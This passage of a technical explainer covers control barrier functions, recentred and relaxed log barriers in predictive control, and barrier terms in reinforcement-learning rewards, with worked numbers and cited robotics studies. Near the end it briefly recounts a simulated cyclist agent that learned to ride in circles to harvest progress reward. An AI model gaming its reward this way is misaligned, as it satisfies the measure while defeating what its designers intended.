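| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.0038 |
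| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.000004 |
| 1 | 0 | undefined |
| 1.1 | −0.095 | undefined |

The main advantage of the zeroing form, shown in the last row, is that it still constrains the agent outside the safe set. There h is negative, so the same inequality requires the margin to increase, and the agent has to move back at a speed of at least 0.095. The reciprocal form provides no constraint there.

Ames and colleagues turned to the zeroing form, whose values stay finite, because unbounded values may be undesirable in software that runs on a machine in real time. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) add that it also handles disturbances better, because there are "two sides of zero" but only "one side of infinity". If a disturbance makes the reciprocal condition impossible to satisfy, the control input must become infinite and the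 equations of motion no longer have a solution. With the zeroing form, the state can cross the boundary under a finite input, and the controller then brings it back.

Their cruise-control simulation shows how far outside the safe set the state can go. The rear car must keep a gap of at least 1.8 seconds times its speed, and the margin is the actual gap minus that distance. The controller assumes a flat road, but the simulated road has gradients of up to about 10 per cent. The slope reduces the margin by at most 1.8 × 9.81 × 0.1 = 1.766 metres per second. With γ = 5, a violation of y metres produces a correction of 5y metres per second, so the violation can't grow beyond 1.766/5 = 0.353 metres. The largest violation in the simulation was within a millimetre of that limit. A larger γ shrinks the violation but requires harder braking. A violation of 35 centimetres is minor if the required gap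 already includes a reserve, but serious if zero margin means contact.

### A limit on each action

The zeroing form constrains actions, so the agent can't trade it against reward. A steeper reward draws an agent with a barrier cost closer to the edge, whereas the zeroing condition's speed limit at x = 0.9 is 0.11 for any reward. But an agent rewarded for moving right will always move at the speed limit and slowly approach x = 1. A designer who wants to keep it farther from the edge has to build that distance into the margin, for example by using h = 0.81 − x² to keep the agent below 0.9.

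A controller usually enforces the condition with a filter. The filter takes the action that the main controller or a learned policy proposes and finds the closest action that satisfies the inequality. In *Safety-Critical Control for Robots*, Yu describes this as making minimal changes to the desired control. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, the inequality is linear in the action and the search is a quadratic program, a small convex problem that a computer can solve at every control step. Ames and colleagues add the performance goal to the same program as a soft constraint, so their cruise control drops below its target speed whenever necessary to keep a safe gap behind a slower car.

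The program has no solution if no available action satisfies the inequality. A car with weak brakes that is closing fast may be certain to crash even while the gap is positive, so the gap alone is a poor margin. In *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, Squires, Odom and Kira (2025) describe a better margin, in which h is the smallest gap that would occur if the car now started a predetermined evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking. While h is positive, at least one safe action exists. The filter can also cause deadlock, in which a robot halts because the only safe action cancels all progress toward the goal, much as a potential field can trap it. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, list infeasibility and deadlock as open problems for filters on learned policies.

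### Overshoot between time steps

All these proofs assume that the controller reacts continuously. A computer instead reads the state, chooses an action and holds it until the next reading, and in that interval a steep barrier can cause the system to leave the safe set.

Suppose the agent on the interval moves at a speed equal to the net push on it, with reward x and a log barrier of weight 0.1. It settles at 0.905, where a time step of 0.03 causes no trouble. If a disturbance carries it to 0.999, the barrier's slope is 999.5, which the weight scales to a push of about 100 toward the centre. In one time step, that push moves the agent about 3 units to near −2, far outside the opposite edge. The logarithm is undefined there, but the formula for its slope still returns a number, with the wrong sign. If the program kept using that formula, the reward would pull the agent back only to −1.105,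 where the barrier's outward push would cancel the reward's pull and hold the agent outside the safe set.

With a shorter time step, the agent has to start closer to the edge to jump across the whole interval, but no time step is short enough to rule this out. At distance d from the edge the push is about w/d, so the jump happens whenever the time step exceeds roughly 2d/w. The inverse barrier held the agent further from the edge in continuous time, but it does far worse here. At x = 0.999 its push is about 50,000, so one step of 0.03 moves the agent 1,500 units.

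The zeroing form has no infinite push, but it can also fail if the controller checks it only at each reading. At x = 0.01 the margin hardly changes with position, so the condition allows a speed of 50. Held for 0.03, that speed takes the agent to 1.51, outside the safe set. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) adds an allowance to the condition for the error that can build up between readings. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead accepts small violations and shows that the state stays in a slightly enlarged set if the controller samples fast enough. Squires and colleagues note that short steps make reinforcement learning harder, and cite a simulation that had to run at 200 steps per second to avoid collisions.

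A more direct remedy is to predict the next state and put the condition on its margin:

h(next) ≥ αh(now), with α between 0 and 1.

With α = 0.97, an agent at x = 0.01 may go no further than x = 0.17 in one step. If the prediction is right, the agent will still be in the safe set at the next reading. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) adds a buffer to a similar condition so that the state is also safe between readings.

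Finding the closest safe action can be computationally difficult because the problem can become non-convex even when the dynamics are linear. Squires and colleagues tested approximate searches on simulated aircraft and on simulated cars merging into traffic. They recorded no safety violations, and performance matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Overrides chosen without regard to their distance from the policy's proposed action were also competitive, so finding the closest safe action exactly may matter less than guaranteeing safety.

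### Exit probabilities under noise

A controller cannot predict the next state exactly when that state is partly random. In *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024) give an example in which no controller can guarantee safety. The next position is the controller's choice plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the safe set is again the interval from −1 to 1. Even with the best choice, which is to aim for the centre, the noise carries the state out of the set on about 32 per cent of steps. The chance of staying inside for ten steps is only 2 per cent.

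In continuous time, infinite barriers have a theoretical advantage under noise. A 2021 paper claimed that the zeroing form keeps a randomly disturbed system safe with probability one. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted this with a counterexample and proved that the reciprocal form does give such a guarantee. The two forms differ because an unlucky run of noise near the boundary can overcome a finite push back toward safety. But *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) points out that the reciprocal form needs unbounded inputs at the boundary, so no physical actuator can deliver the guarantee in full.

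For digital controllers, researchers instead bound the exit probability, the chance that the state leaves the safe set within K steps. If the controller keeps the average next margin at or above α times the present one, an older bound puts the exit probability at no more than 1 − αᴷh(0)/M, where h(0) is the initial margin and M is the largest possible margin. This bound does not depend on the size of the noise, so it is pessimistic when the noise is small. Cosner and colleagues derived a bound that uses the variance of the margin at each step and the most the margin can fall below its average in one step.

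That worst fall is hard to bound tightly for learned barriers. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) trained a network to serve as the margin h, with a final layer that keeps its output between −1 and 1. Because Gaussian noise is unbounded, the only certain limit on a one-step fall is the full range of the output, 2. Their new bound replaces this limit with a cut-off the designer chooses and adds the small probability that any step falls further than the cut-off.

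In an example calculation, α = 0.95, the margin starts at its maximum of 1, and noise gives it a standard deviation of 0.01 per step.

| Bound | Limit on a one-step fall | Exit probability within 25 steps, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Older bound | not used | 72% |
| Cosner and colleagues | 2 | 54% |
| Cosner and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.12% |
| Kaypak and colleagues, Gaussian noise | cut-off at 0.05 | 0.011% |

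Kaypak and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated drive around a circle. The bound from Cosner and colleagues stayed close to one throughout, while the new bound was close to zero for 25 steps. For 40 and 50 steps, the new bound rose whenever the car came near a wall. One reason is the factor αᴷ, which reduces the weight given to the starting margin to 28 per cent after 25 steps and 8 per cent after 50. Each step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the near-zero bound for 25 steps covers half a second of a 20-second drive.

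The trained system did much better than the bound, breaking no safety constraint in 1,000 test episodes of each of six tasks. A comparison system that subtracted 1,000 from the reward for unsafe states was equally safe in five tasks, but in the sixth only 89.5 per cent of its episodes were safe. The bounds also assume that the learned safe set lies inside the real one, and they use the true noise distribution, which a robot in the field would have to estimate.

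Other recent methods relax different assumptions. *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (2026) covers controllers that can only estimate their state. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes controllers that sample many possible disturbances and choose an action safe under all of them.

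## Predictive control with recentred and relaxed barriers

Model predictive control looks further ahead than a filter that checks only the next predicted state. At each time step, the controller measures the current state and uses a model of the system to find the inputs with the lowest predicted cost over the next N steps. It applies only the first of these inputs, then replans at the next step. Replanning corrects for errors in the model, and planning ahead lets the controller slow the system well before it reaches a limit.

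The cost is usually the squared distance from a target plus the squared size of the inputs, and the limits on states and inputs enter as constraints. An interior-point solver enforces these constraints by lowering the barrier weight toward zero along the central path, so the final plan can come right up to a limit. Wills and Heath (2004), in *Barrier function based model predictive control*, instead kept the weight at a fixed positive value, possibly a large one, to make the controller cautious near the limits. The barrier then applies to every state and input in the plan, but the real system stays inside the safe set only as far as the model predicts it correctly.

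### Moving the minimum to the target

A barrier with a fixed weight w pulls the system off its target unless the barrier's minimum is at the target. Suppose the position x must stay between −1 and 3 and the target is 0. The log barrier −ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x/3) has its minimum at the midpoint, x = 1. Its slope at the target is −1 + 1/3 = −2/3, so the barrier pushes the system towards larger x. If the task cost is x² and the system can rest anywhere, the system settles at x = 0.03 for w = 0.1, at 0.23 for w = 1 and at 0.72 for w = 10.

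Engineers often remove a steady error with integral action, which adds up the error over time and pushes harder until the error disappears. Wills and Heath (2002) report in *Using a Modified Predictor-Corrector Algorithm for Model Predictive Control* that even integral action doesn't guarantee that a controller with a plain log barrier reaches its target, so they recentred the barrier.

Gradient recentring subtracts the barrier's tangent at the chosen centre c:

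B(x) − B(c) − B′(c)(x − c).

In the example c = 0, B(0) = 0 and B′(0) = −2/3, so the recentred barrier is

−ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x/3) + (2/3)x.

The recentred barrier's value and slope are zero at x = 0. The log barrier is convex here, so it lies above its tangent at x = 0 at every other point, and the recentred cost is positive there. The cost still goes to infinity at both limits, because the added term is never larger than 2 in the safe set. With this barrier, the system settles at exactly 0 for every weight.

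Feller and Ebenbauer (2015), in *Relaxed Logarithmic Barrier Function Based Model Predictive Control of Linear Systems*, also describe weight recentring, which adds no linear term. It multiplies the logarithm of each constraint by a factor of at least 1, chosen so that the slopes cancel at the target. In the example the left wall pushes with a force of 1 at x = 0 and the right wall with 1/3, so the right wall needs a factor of 3:

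−ln(1 + x) − 3 ln(1 − x/3).

This is the same function that Rayabagi and colleagues' asymmetric formula gives for limits of −1 and 3. The two kinds of recentring change the steepness differently:

| Position x | Slope, plain log barrier | Slope, gradient recentring | Slope, weight recentring |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | −9.7 | −9.1 | −9.2 |
| 0 | −0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
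| 2.9 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 29.7 |

Gradient recentring adds 2/3 to the slope everywhere, which matters in the middle but hardly at all near the walls, where the slope is already large. Weight recentring makes the right-hand wall three times as steep all the way to the edge. If a reward of slope 1 draws the system to the right and w = 0.01, the system stops 0.010 from the wall under the plain barrier and under gradient recentring, but 0.030 under weight recentring. Weight recentring therefore adds extra margin at the more distant limit, whether or not that limit is the more dangerous one.

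Wills and Heath simulated a small system whose input had to stay between −1 and 0.4. A plain log barrier would have drawn that input toward −0.3. They tested the recentred controller against a step disturbance at three values of the barrier weight w. At w = 0.001 the input came very close to its limit. At 0.1 it stayed further away, and at 1 further still. The weight sets how cautious the controller is, as their earlier paper *A recentred barrier for constrained receding horizon control* had described. They later used the method on two separator units in an edible-oil refinery, where high production rates push the actuators to their limits. *Application of barrier function based model predictive control* reports favourable results.

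### Relaxing the wall

A recentred barrier is still infinite at the boundary, so a predictive controller cannot assign a finite cost to a plan if even one predicted state lies outside the safe set. Hauser writes in *Projection Operator Stategies in the Optimization of Trajectory Functionals* that it is very difficult to keep a trajectory strictly inside the set while an optimiser is still changing it. The problem is worse once the controller is running, because a disturbance or a faulty sensor reading can put the measured state outside the safe set. Every plan must start from that state, so the optimisation has no solution.

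The relaxed log barrier removes the infinity. Below a chosen margin δ, it replaces the logarithm with a parabola:

B(h) = −ln h if h > δ, and ½[((h − 2δ)/δ)² − 1] − ln δ if h ≤ δ.

At h = δ the two pieces have the same value, −ln δ, the same slope, −1/δ, and the same curvature, 1/δ², so the join is smooth. Feller and Ebenbauer trace the idea to optimisation research of the early 1990s and credit Hauser and Saccon with bringing it to trajectory planning in 2006. With δ = 0.1 the two barriers compare as follows:

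| Margin h | Log barrier | Its slope | Relaxed barrier | Its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | −5 | 1.61 | −5 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | −20 | 2.93 | −15 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | −100 | 3.61 | −19 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 3.80 | −20 |
| −0.1 | undefined | undefined | 6.30 | −30 |

The relaxed cost is finite both inside and outside the safe set. Its slope keeps growing outside, so it always pushes back toward safety, and its curvature never exceeds 1/δ². Feller and Ebenbauer also offer an exponential extension that rises faster outside, and a later design for reinforcement learning uses a linear one.

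The cap on curvature prevents the overshoot between time steps. With the same weight and time step, the agent that jumped from 0.999 to about −2 under the log barrier moves only to 0.910 under the relaxed barrier with δ = 0.1, which is close to its settling point of 0.905. If a disturbance pushes the agent out to 1.1, the next step brings it back to 0.86.

But with a relaxed barrier, a steep enough reward can push the agent through the wall. If the agent is at distance h from a flat wall and its reward rises with slope r toward the wall, the log barrier stops it at h = w/r. The relaxed barrier stops it in the same place if w/r is at least δ, because the agent never enters the relaxed part. Otherwise the agent stops at h = 2δ − rδ²/w, which is negative, meaning past the wall, once r exceeds 2w/δ. With w = δ = 0.1, a reward slope of 1 leaves the agent 0.1 inside, a slope of 2 puts it on the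 boundary, and a slope of 10 puts it 0.8 outside. Cutting δ to 0.01 brings the agent with slope 10 back to 0.01 inside.

A designer who lowers the weight must therefore lower δ too. Hauser's procedure starts with both at 1, finds the best trajectory, divides both by ten and repeats. If the trajectory is not strictly inside the safe set, the procedure lowers δ further.

### Convergence and the size of violations

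Because the relaxed barrier is finite everywhere, a predictive controller can bring the system back from any starting point. Feller and Ebenbauer proved this for linear systems under the following conditions:

- The model is exact, and no disturbance acts on the system.
- The constraints are linear, and the target is strictly inside them.
- Some linear feedback rule can bring the system to rest at the target.
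- The barrier is recentred at the target and uses the quadratic extension, and δ is small enough that the barrier is not relaxed at the target itself.
- The plan's cost includes a terminal cost, a quadratic charge on the last predicted state, which is large enough to cover what happens after the plan ends.

Under these conditions the state converges to the target from every starting point, for every barrier weight and every such δ.

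The proof uses the cost of the best plan, V, as a Lyapunov function. After the controller applies the first input, adding one step of linear feedback to the end of the remaining plan gives a complete plan for the next time step. This new plan no longer includes the cost of the step just taken, and the added step lowers the terminal cost by at least the cost of that added step. The best new plan has a cost no higher than this one, so V falls at every step until the system reaches the target.

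Recentring and relaxation both matter for the terminal cost. Recentring gives the barrier zero value and zero slope at the target, and relaxation caps its curvature at a multiple of 1/δ², so a quadratic function can bound it everywhere. In the example with limits of −1 and 3, the gradient-recentred barrier is never more than x²/δ². No quadratic can bound an infinite barrier near the walls, so designs with infinite barriers require every plan to end inside a small region around the target. The relaxed design drops that requirement, but its terminal cost grows in proportion to w/δ². At w = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 this factor is 10,000, and so large a penalty on the last state distorts the plan.

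Convergence alone doesn't keep the system safe on the way. A further result limits how far it can stray. Let V(x₀) be the cost of the best plan from the starting state x₀, and let U(x₀) be the lowest possible task cost from x₀ if there were no constraints. Since V falls at each step by at least the cost of that step, all the costs the system will ever incur add up to at most V(x₀). At least U(x₀) of that total is task cost, which leaves at most V(x₀) − U(x₀) for the barrier. No recentred barrier cost is negative, so at every time step

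w × B ≤ V(x₀) − U(x₀).

Write a for the right-hand side divided by w. The barrier cost never exceeds a, and because it rises without limit outside the safe set, the violation is limited too. For a constraint whose margin is 1 at the target, Feller and Ebenbauer's formula gives these limits when a = 10:

| Relaxation margin δ | Largest possible violation |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.017 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 |
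| 0.0001 | 0.000014 |

To rule out any violation, δ must be below about e^(½ − a). That is 0.00007 for a = 10 and 0.000000003 for a = 20, so a start that forces the system close to its limits soon requires an impractically small δ. In the design with the quadratic terminal cost, a smaller δ also raises V. Feller and Ebenbauer proved that a small enough δ still exists for any closed, bounded set of starts strictly inside the region from which the system can reach the target within the plan without breaking a constraint. In practice, they recommend tolerating a small violation, and they give a procedure that shrinks δ until the computed bound on the violation is within the chosen tolerance.

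In their numerical example, the controller pushes a body along a line. The body's position must stay between −2 and 3, its speed at or below 0.8 and its acceleration between −2 and 1. With w = 0.01 and a time step of 0.1, they varied δ between 0.1 and 0.0001 from one allowed start, and the path stayed within all the limits once δ was small enough. A second run started at position −1.75 with a velocity of −1, already over the speed limit. Even at the full permitted acceleration, the body would travel to −2.2 before stopping, so no plan could satisfy the constraints and a controller with an infinite barrier would have failed. With δ = 0.001, the relaxed controllers all brought the body to the target.

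The example also shows how conservative the strict guarantee is. Feller and Ebenbauer set δ = 0.000001 and mapped the initial states for which their bound rules out any constraint violation. For the design with the quadratic terminal cost, which has the simplest proof, this region was too small to draw. The regions where the bound keeps any violation to at most 0.001 were much larger.

These results assume that the controller finds the best plan at every step, which may not be possible on a slow computer. *A stabilizing iteration scheme for model predictive control* (Feller and Ebenbauer, 2016) removed this assumption. Its controller starts from the previous plan, shifted by one step, and improves it as often as time allows. The paper proved that the system still converges even if the controller makes only one improvement per time step. The bound on violations shrinks over time and reaches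 zero after finitely many steps, although a poor first plan makes it larger at first.

### Friction limits on a walking robot

Grandia, Farshidian and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback MPC for Torque-Controlled Legged Robots*, used the relaxed barrier on ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to stop its feet from slipping. A foot slips when the sideways force on it exceeds the friction coefficient times the force pressing it to the ground. With the coefficient they assumed, 0.7, the margin is

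h = 0.7F_z − √(F_x² + F_y²),

where F_z is the pressing force and F_x and F_y are the sideways forces.

Their planner alternates between simulating the robot under its current feedback rule and improving the rule with a quadratic approximation of the cost. The relaxed barrier avoids two problems that a logarithmic barrier would cause here. The simulated forces can cross the friction limit, beyond which the logarithm is undefined, and the logarithm's huge curvature close to the limit makes the quadratic approximation inaccurate.

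ANYmal could walk stably with only 15 new plans a second, in simulation and on the real robot. Between plans it applied the planned forces plus a correction proportional to its deviation from the plan. These corrections are calculated using the barrier's curvature, so they account for the friction limit without extra computation. The barrier still depends on an assumed friction coefficient, so on a more slippery floor a foot could slip while its calculated margin was positive.

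### A learned driving policy

Planning at every step takes time, most of which a trained policy can avoid. *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2021) uses the recentred, relaxed barrier in an actor-critic method for vehicles. Actor-critic methods train an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate the future cost of a state.

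Zhang and colleagues argue that adding a barrier to the cost is not enough, because the barrier changes so fast near the boundary that the cost can jump between time steps and the networks' weights may diverge. They therefore built the barrier into both the critic and the actor. The critic's estimate is a small network's output plus a learned multiple of the barrier cost, so the network doesn't have to learn the barrier's steep shape. The actor's output includes learned multiples of the barrier's slope, which act as a repulsive force. The method also uses a model of the vehicle to predict the policy's cost ten steps ahead, because the constraints can change as obstacles move.

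The natural centre is the next point on the vehicle's path, but a moving obstacle may occupy that point. In that case, Zhang and colleagues advise choosing a point far from the boundary, in the middle of the safe set if possible.

Their recentring formula assumes a convex safe set, but the space around an obstacle is not convex. For a round obstacle of radius 1 centred at the origin and a chosen centre at (2, 0), gradient recentring turns −ln h into −ln h + (x − 2), where h is the distance to the obstacle's surface. This cost is zero at the chosen centre but −5.7 at (−3, 0), on the far side of the obstacle. The chosen centre is not even a local minimum, because the cost also falls as the vehicle moves sideways from it. Zhang and colleagues gave the barrier a weight of only 0.001 in their obstacle tests, so this error would have had little effect on the vehicle.

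The method was tested in Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated safety tasks, against three established algorithms: constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and versions of TRPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier.

| Method | Collisions, random obstacles | Target reached | Collisions, obstacles in the way | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 10% | 90% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| TRPO with multiplier | 9.5% | 90.5% | 83.5% | 16.5% |
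| PPO with multiplier | 9.5% | 90.5% | 80% | 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues, no look-ahead | 2.5% | 97.5% | 23% | 77% |
| Zhang and colleagues, with look-ahead | 0% | 94.5% | 0% | 59.5% |

With the look-ahead, the vehicle never collided, but it failed to arrive in about 40% of runs when obstacles blocked the way. Training took 1.7 seconds, compared with roughly seven hours for the other algorithms. Much of that difference comes from the vehicle model, which the other algorithms did not have.

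The barrier cost probably contributed little to the result, because its relaxation margin of 0.05 was large for a weight of 0.001. Suppose an obstacle of radius 1 metre is centred on the target. A vehicle that stops at the obstacle's surface, a metre from the target, incurs a task cost of 1. A vehicle that drives to the target, a metre deep inside the obstacle, incurs a barrier cost of at most about 0.24, so the collision has the lower total cost. The other likely causes are the repulsive terms in the actor, the look-ahead and the enlarged obstacle radius that Zhang and colleagues used as a safety margin. Their tests isolate only the effect of the look-ahead.

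They also trained two standard algorithms, DDPG and soft actor-critic, on the same barrier cost without the special networks, and neither converged. They attribute this to sudden jumps in the barrier, but that is unlikely because at these settings the barrier adds only 0.0045 to the cost at an obstacle's surface.

In tests on a real wheeled robot, the learned policy overtook a slower vehicle on the same path every time. Three predictive controllers also avoided collisions, but they stayed stuck behind the slower vehicle when the points marking the path were close together. The learned policy took 0.04 milliseconds per decision, while the predictive controllers averaged between 94 and 140 milliseconds, with a limit of 100.

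Zhang and colleagues also let a full-size electric car learn while it drove. They limited the car's sideways distance from its path, using the road edges as the first constraint and tighter limits near obstacles. This safe set is an interval, so recentring works as intended. The car avoided the obstacles and returned quickly to its path.

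## Barrier terms in a reinforcement learner's reward

Zhang and colleagues built the barrier into their networks and used a model of the vehicle to look ahead. Most reinforcement learners have no such model, and the simplest way to give them a barrier is to subtract its weighted cost, wB(h), from the reward r at every time step. The barrier applies to the state at each moment, as it did for a robot near a wall. But the agent learns by trying random actions, so the algorithm works with the average barrier cost over all the states those actions lead to, which can be infinite even when every single cost is finite.

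### Average costs under random exploration

Suppose exploration makes the margin equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. As with the agent that noise scattered over the interval, the average log barrier cost is finite, here exactly 1, and the average inverse barrier cost is infinite. The log barrier's slope also has size 1/h, so its average is infinite too. The averages build up as follows when smaller and smaller margins count toward them:

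| Margins included | Average log barrier cost | Average log barrier slope, or average inverse barrier cost |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.1 | 0.67 | 2.3 |
| above 0.001 | 0.99 | 6.9 |
| above 0.000001 | 1.00 | 13.8 |
| all | 1 | infinite |

As a learner collects more samples, some of them fall closer to the edge of the safe set. Its estimate of the average log barrier cost still converges to 1, but its estimate of the average inverse barrier cost keeps growing.

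Many policy-gradient algorithms never compute the barrier's slope. They try actions, record the costs and make the lower-cost actions more likely, so they only need the average cost to be finite. The slope matters when an algorithm differentiates the cost through a simulator, or when it trains an actor using the slope of a critic that has learned the cost.

Gaussian noise, a common choice for exploration, causes a worse problem because it has no upper limit. Suppose the agent in the interval example aims for a position and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 moves it off target. An agent that aims for the centre leaves the interval about once in 1.7 million steps, while one that aims for 0.9 leaves it on 31 per cent of steps. The exact barrier cost is infinite outside the interval, so any chance of leaving makes the expected cost infinite. Every policy therefore has the same expected cost,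 and training has no basis for preferring the more cautious agent. An advanced AI that ranked its plans by expected barrier cost would have the same problem.

A finite penalty for leaving the safe set ranks the cautious agent above the careless one again. With a penalty of 10, the average penalty per step is 0.000006 for the cautious agent and 3.1 for the careless one. Limiting the noise also works, because if it never exceeds 0.2, every aim between −0.8 and 0.8 has a finite log barrier cost. But the designer then has to know the largest possible disturbance, whether it comes from the agent's own exploration or from the world.

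### From the reward to the critic

A training run sees samples, not exact averages, so the infinity stays hidden until the agent first crosses the boundary. Even the agent that aims for the centre has a 44 per cent chance of doing so within a million steps. The cost then enters the critic's target, the number the critic learns to predict:

target = r − wB(h) + β × (critic's estimate for the next state),

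where β, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. If B is infinite or undefined, so is the target, and one update on it can leave the network's weights undefined. Clipping the cost to a large finite number keeps the arithmetic going but flattens the wall.

Large finite costs also cause problems. With w = 1, a margin of 0.001 gives an inverse barrier cost of 1,000. A critic usually learns by reducing its squared error, so each sample affects the update in proportion to its error. In a batch of 256 samples where the other 255 are off by 1, this sample has almost four times the effect of all the others combined. Later updates spread the cost to earlier states, and with β = 0.99, a state a hundred steps earlier receives 366 of the 1,000. The log barrier cost at the same margin is only 6.9, which a critic can handle. But its slope there is 1,000, and a network that has seen few such states will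 probably learn a much gentler slope.

Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) showed in *Guided by Guardrails* that finite penalties can prevent an agent from learning when they accumulate. A simulated wheeled robot received a reward of 10 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 10 for colliding with an obstacle. Collisions did not end the episode, so the robot was penalised at every step it stayed in contact. At 0.2 metres per second, crossing the 0.4-metre obstacle takes 20 steps, for a total penalty of 200, twenty times the reward for reaching the goal. Soft actor-critic did not learn to reach the goal in five million training steps.

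They then tried three ways of using a control barrier function near the obstacle. When it filtered the robot's actions during training, the robot learned to reach the goal but drove through the obstacle once they switched the filter off. The critic gave high values to positions inside the obstacle, since the filter had kept the robot from learning the penalty for a collision. When they instead removed the filter and penalised the robot for departing from the action the filter would have chosen, the robot learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle. The third method succeeded by blending the filter's action with the robot's own and reducing the filter's share to zero over training. By the end, the critic gave negative values inside the obstacle, and the robot avoided it without the filter.

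The experiment shows that the critic needs experience of both the goal and the obstacle, and that the reward alone didn't provide it. It doesn't show that a penalty for departing from the safe action would fail on its own, because that penalty was added to the collision penalty.

### Rewards that stay finite

Designers who put barriers in the reward usually choose a function that is finite everywhere. Kim, Lee and Park (2024), in *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards*, used one such function, the relaxed log barrier, on HOUND, a 45-kilogram four-legged robot. The reward at each time step included barrier terms for seven kinds of quantity, including footstep timing, body height and speed error, all with a weight of 0.1.

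The speed error, for example, was supposed to stay between −0.4 and 0.4 metres per second, with a relaxation margin δ of 0.2. Under Kim and colleagues' formula, the barrier deducts 0.18 from the reward when the error is zero, 0.33 at the limit and 1.33 when the error is 1 metre per second. The robot can therefore exceed the limit with a moderate penalty. They wanted this because they aimed to guide the style of movement, not to enforce hard limits. Halving or doubling δ did not noticeably change how well the robot held its commanded speed.

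Kim and colleagues ended a training episode when any part of the robot other than its feet and calves touched something. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that loses 1 per step to the barrier expects to lose about 100 in total if it continues, so it can lose less by falling. To counter this, they trained separate critics for the barrier terms and for the other rewards, which included the penalty for ending early. They standardised each critic's advantage estimates before adding the two with equal weight.

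Standardising keeps a few sharp penalties from dominating the update, but it also removes the barrier's defining ability to outweigh the task by growing large. Multiplying every barrier term by ten, for example, leaves the standardised values unchanged. The robot still learned to gallop at 4.67 metres per second, run on two legs and climb obstacles 58 centimetres high without cameras.

Nilaksh, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Barrier Functions Inspired Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, started from the zeroing condition ḣ ≥ −γh and turned it into a reward:

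r + ḣ + γh.

The added part is positive when the condition holds and negative when it fails. For a quantity s with limits s₁ and s₂ they tried two margins:

- quadratic: h = a(s₂ − s)(s − s₁)
- exponential: h = a[1 − exp(b(s − s₂)) − exp(b(s₁ − s))]

The constants a and b are positive. The quadratic margin is highest midway between the limits and draws the agent there. The exponential margin can be nearly flat inside the limits and fall steeply outside them, which gives the agent more room to explore.

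With limits of −1 and 1 and a = γ = 1, the quadratic version adds 1 − s² − 2sṡ to the reward. At s = 0.9, an agent moving outward at 0.5 loses 0.71 and one moving inward at 0.5 gains 1.09, so the term depends on the agent's velocity as well as its position. For a robot with many joints, the formula adds up the margins, which weakens the term because a joint within its limits can offset one that has passed them. If one joint is at 1.2 and another at 0, the quadratic margins are −0.44 and 1, and the sum is still positive.

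Nilaksh and colleagues first tested the method on a cart that balances a pole. Compared with the policy trained on the standard reward, the policy trained with the quadratic margin used 59 per cent as much energy to steady the pole, and the one trained with the exponential margin used 79 per cent. They then applied the margins to the joint angles of three simulated walkers, which earn reward for running fast. Effort below is the energy used divided by the square of the speed, and time is the number of training steps needed to match the top speed reached with the standard reward. Both are relative to the standard reward.

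| Walker | Quadratic: effort | Quadratic: time | Exponential: effort | Exponential: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Ant | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.36 |

With the better margin for each walker, training was roughly 1.5 to 2.8 times as fast, but no single margin was best in every case, and effort barely fell for Half-Cheetah. The constants in the shaped rewards came from a grid search, and the effort figures are averages over the 100 best runs, so a designer with less time for tuning would probably see smaller gains.

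Nilaksh and colleagues used the exponential margin to train a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, in simulation. The robot used 78 per cent as much energy as it did when trained with the standard reward, and it tracked speeds, turned and jumped more accurately. In hardware trials, the real robot fell once under the standard policy and got up again. It followed its commands without falling under the barrier-trained policy, which had half the training. These results cover speed, energy and smoothness, but not how often a joint passed its limit, and Nilaksh and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety.

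### Guiding a learner or constraining it

Some added rewards speed up learning without changing what the agent finally does. In one early case, a simulated cyclist earned reward for progress toward a goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on every lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed which rewards avoid such faults. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and adds

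βΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from s to s′. Over an episode of T steps starting at s₀, the discounted total of these additions is

βᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because the potential of every state in between enters once with a plus and once with a minus. If the potential is bounded and the episode is long, the first term vanishes. What remains depends only on the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of addition preserves the best policy in every task. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential built into its initial value estimates. Shaping of this kind is a head start, and experience eventually overrides it.

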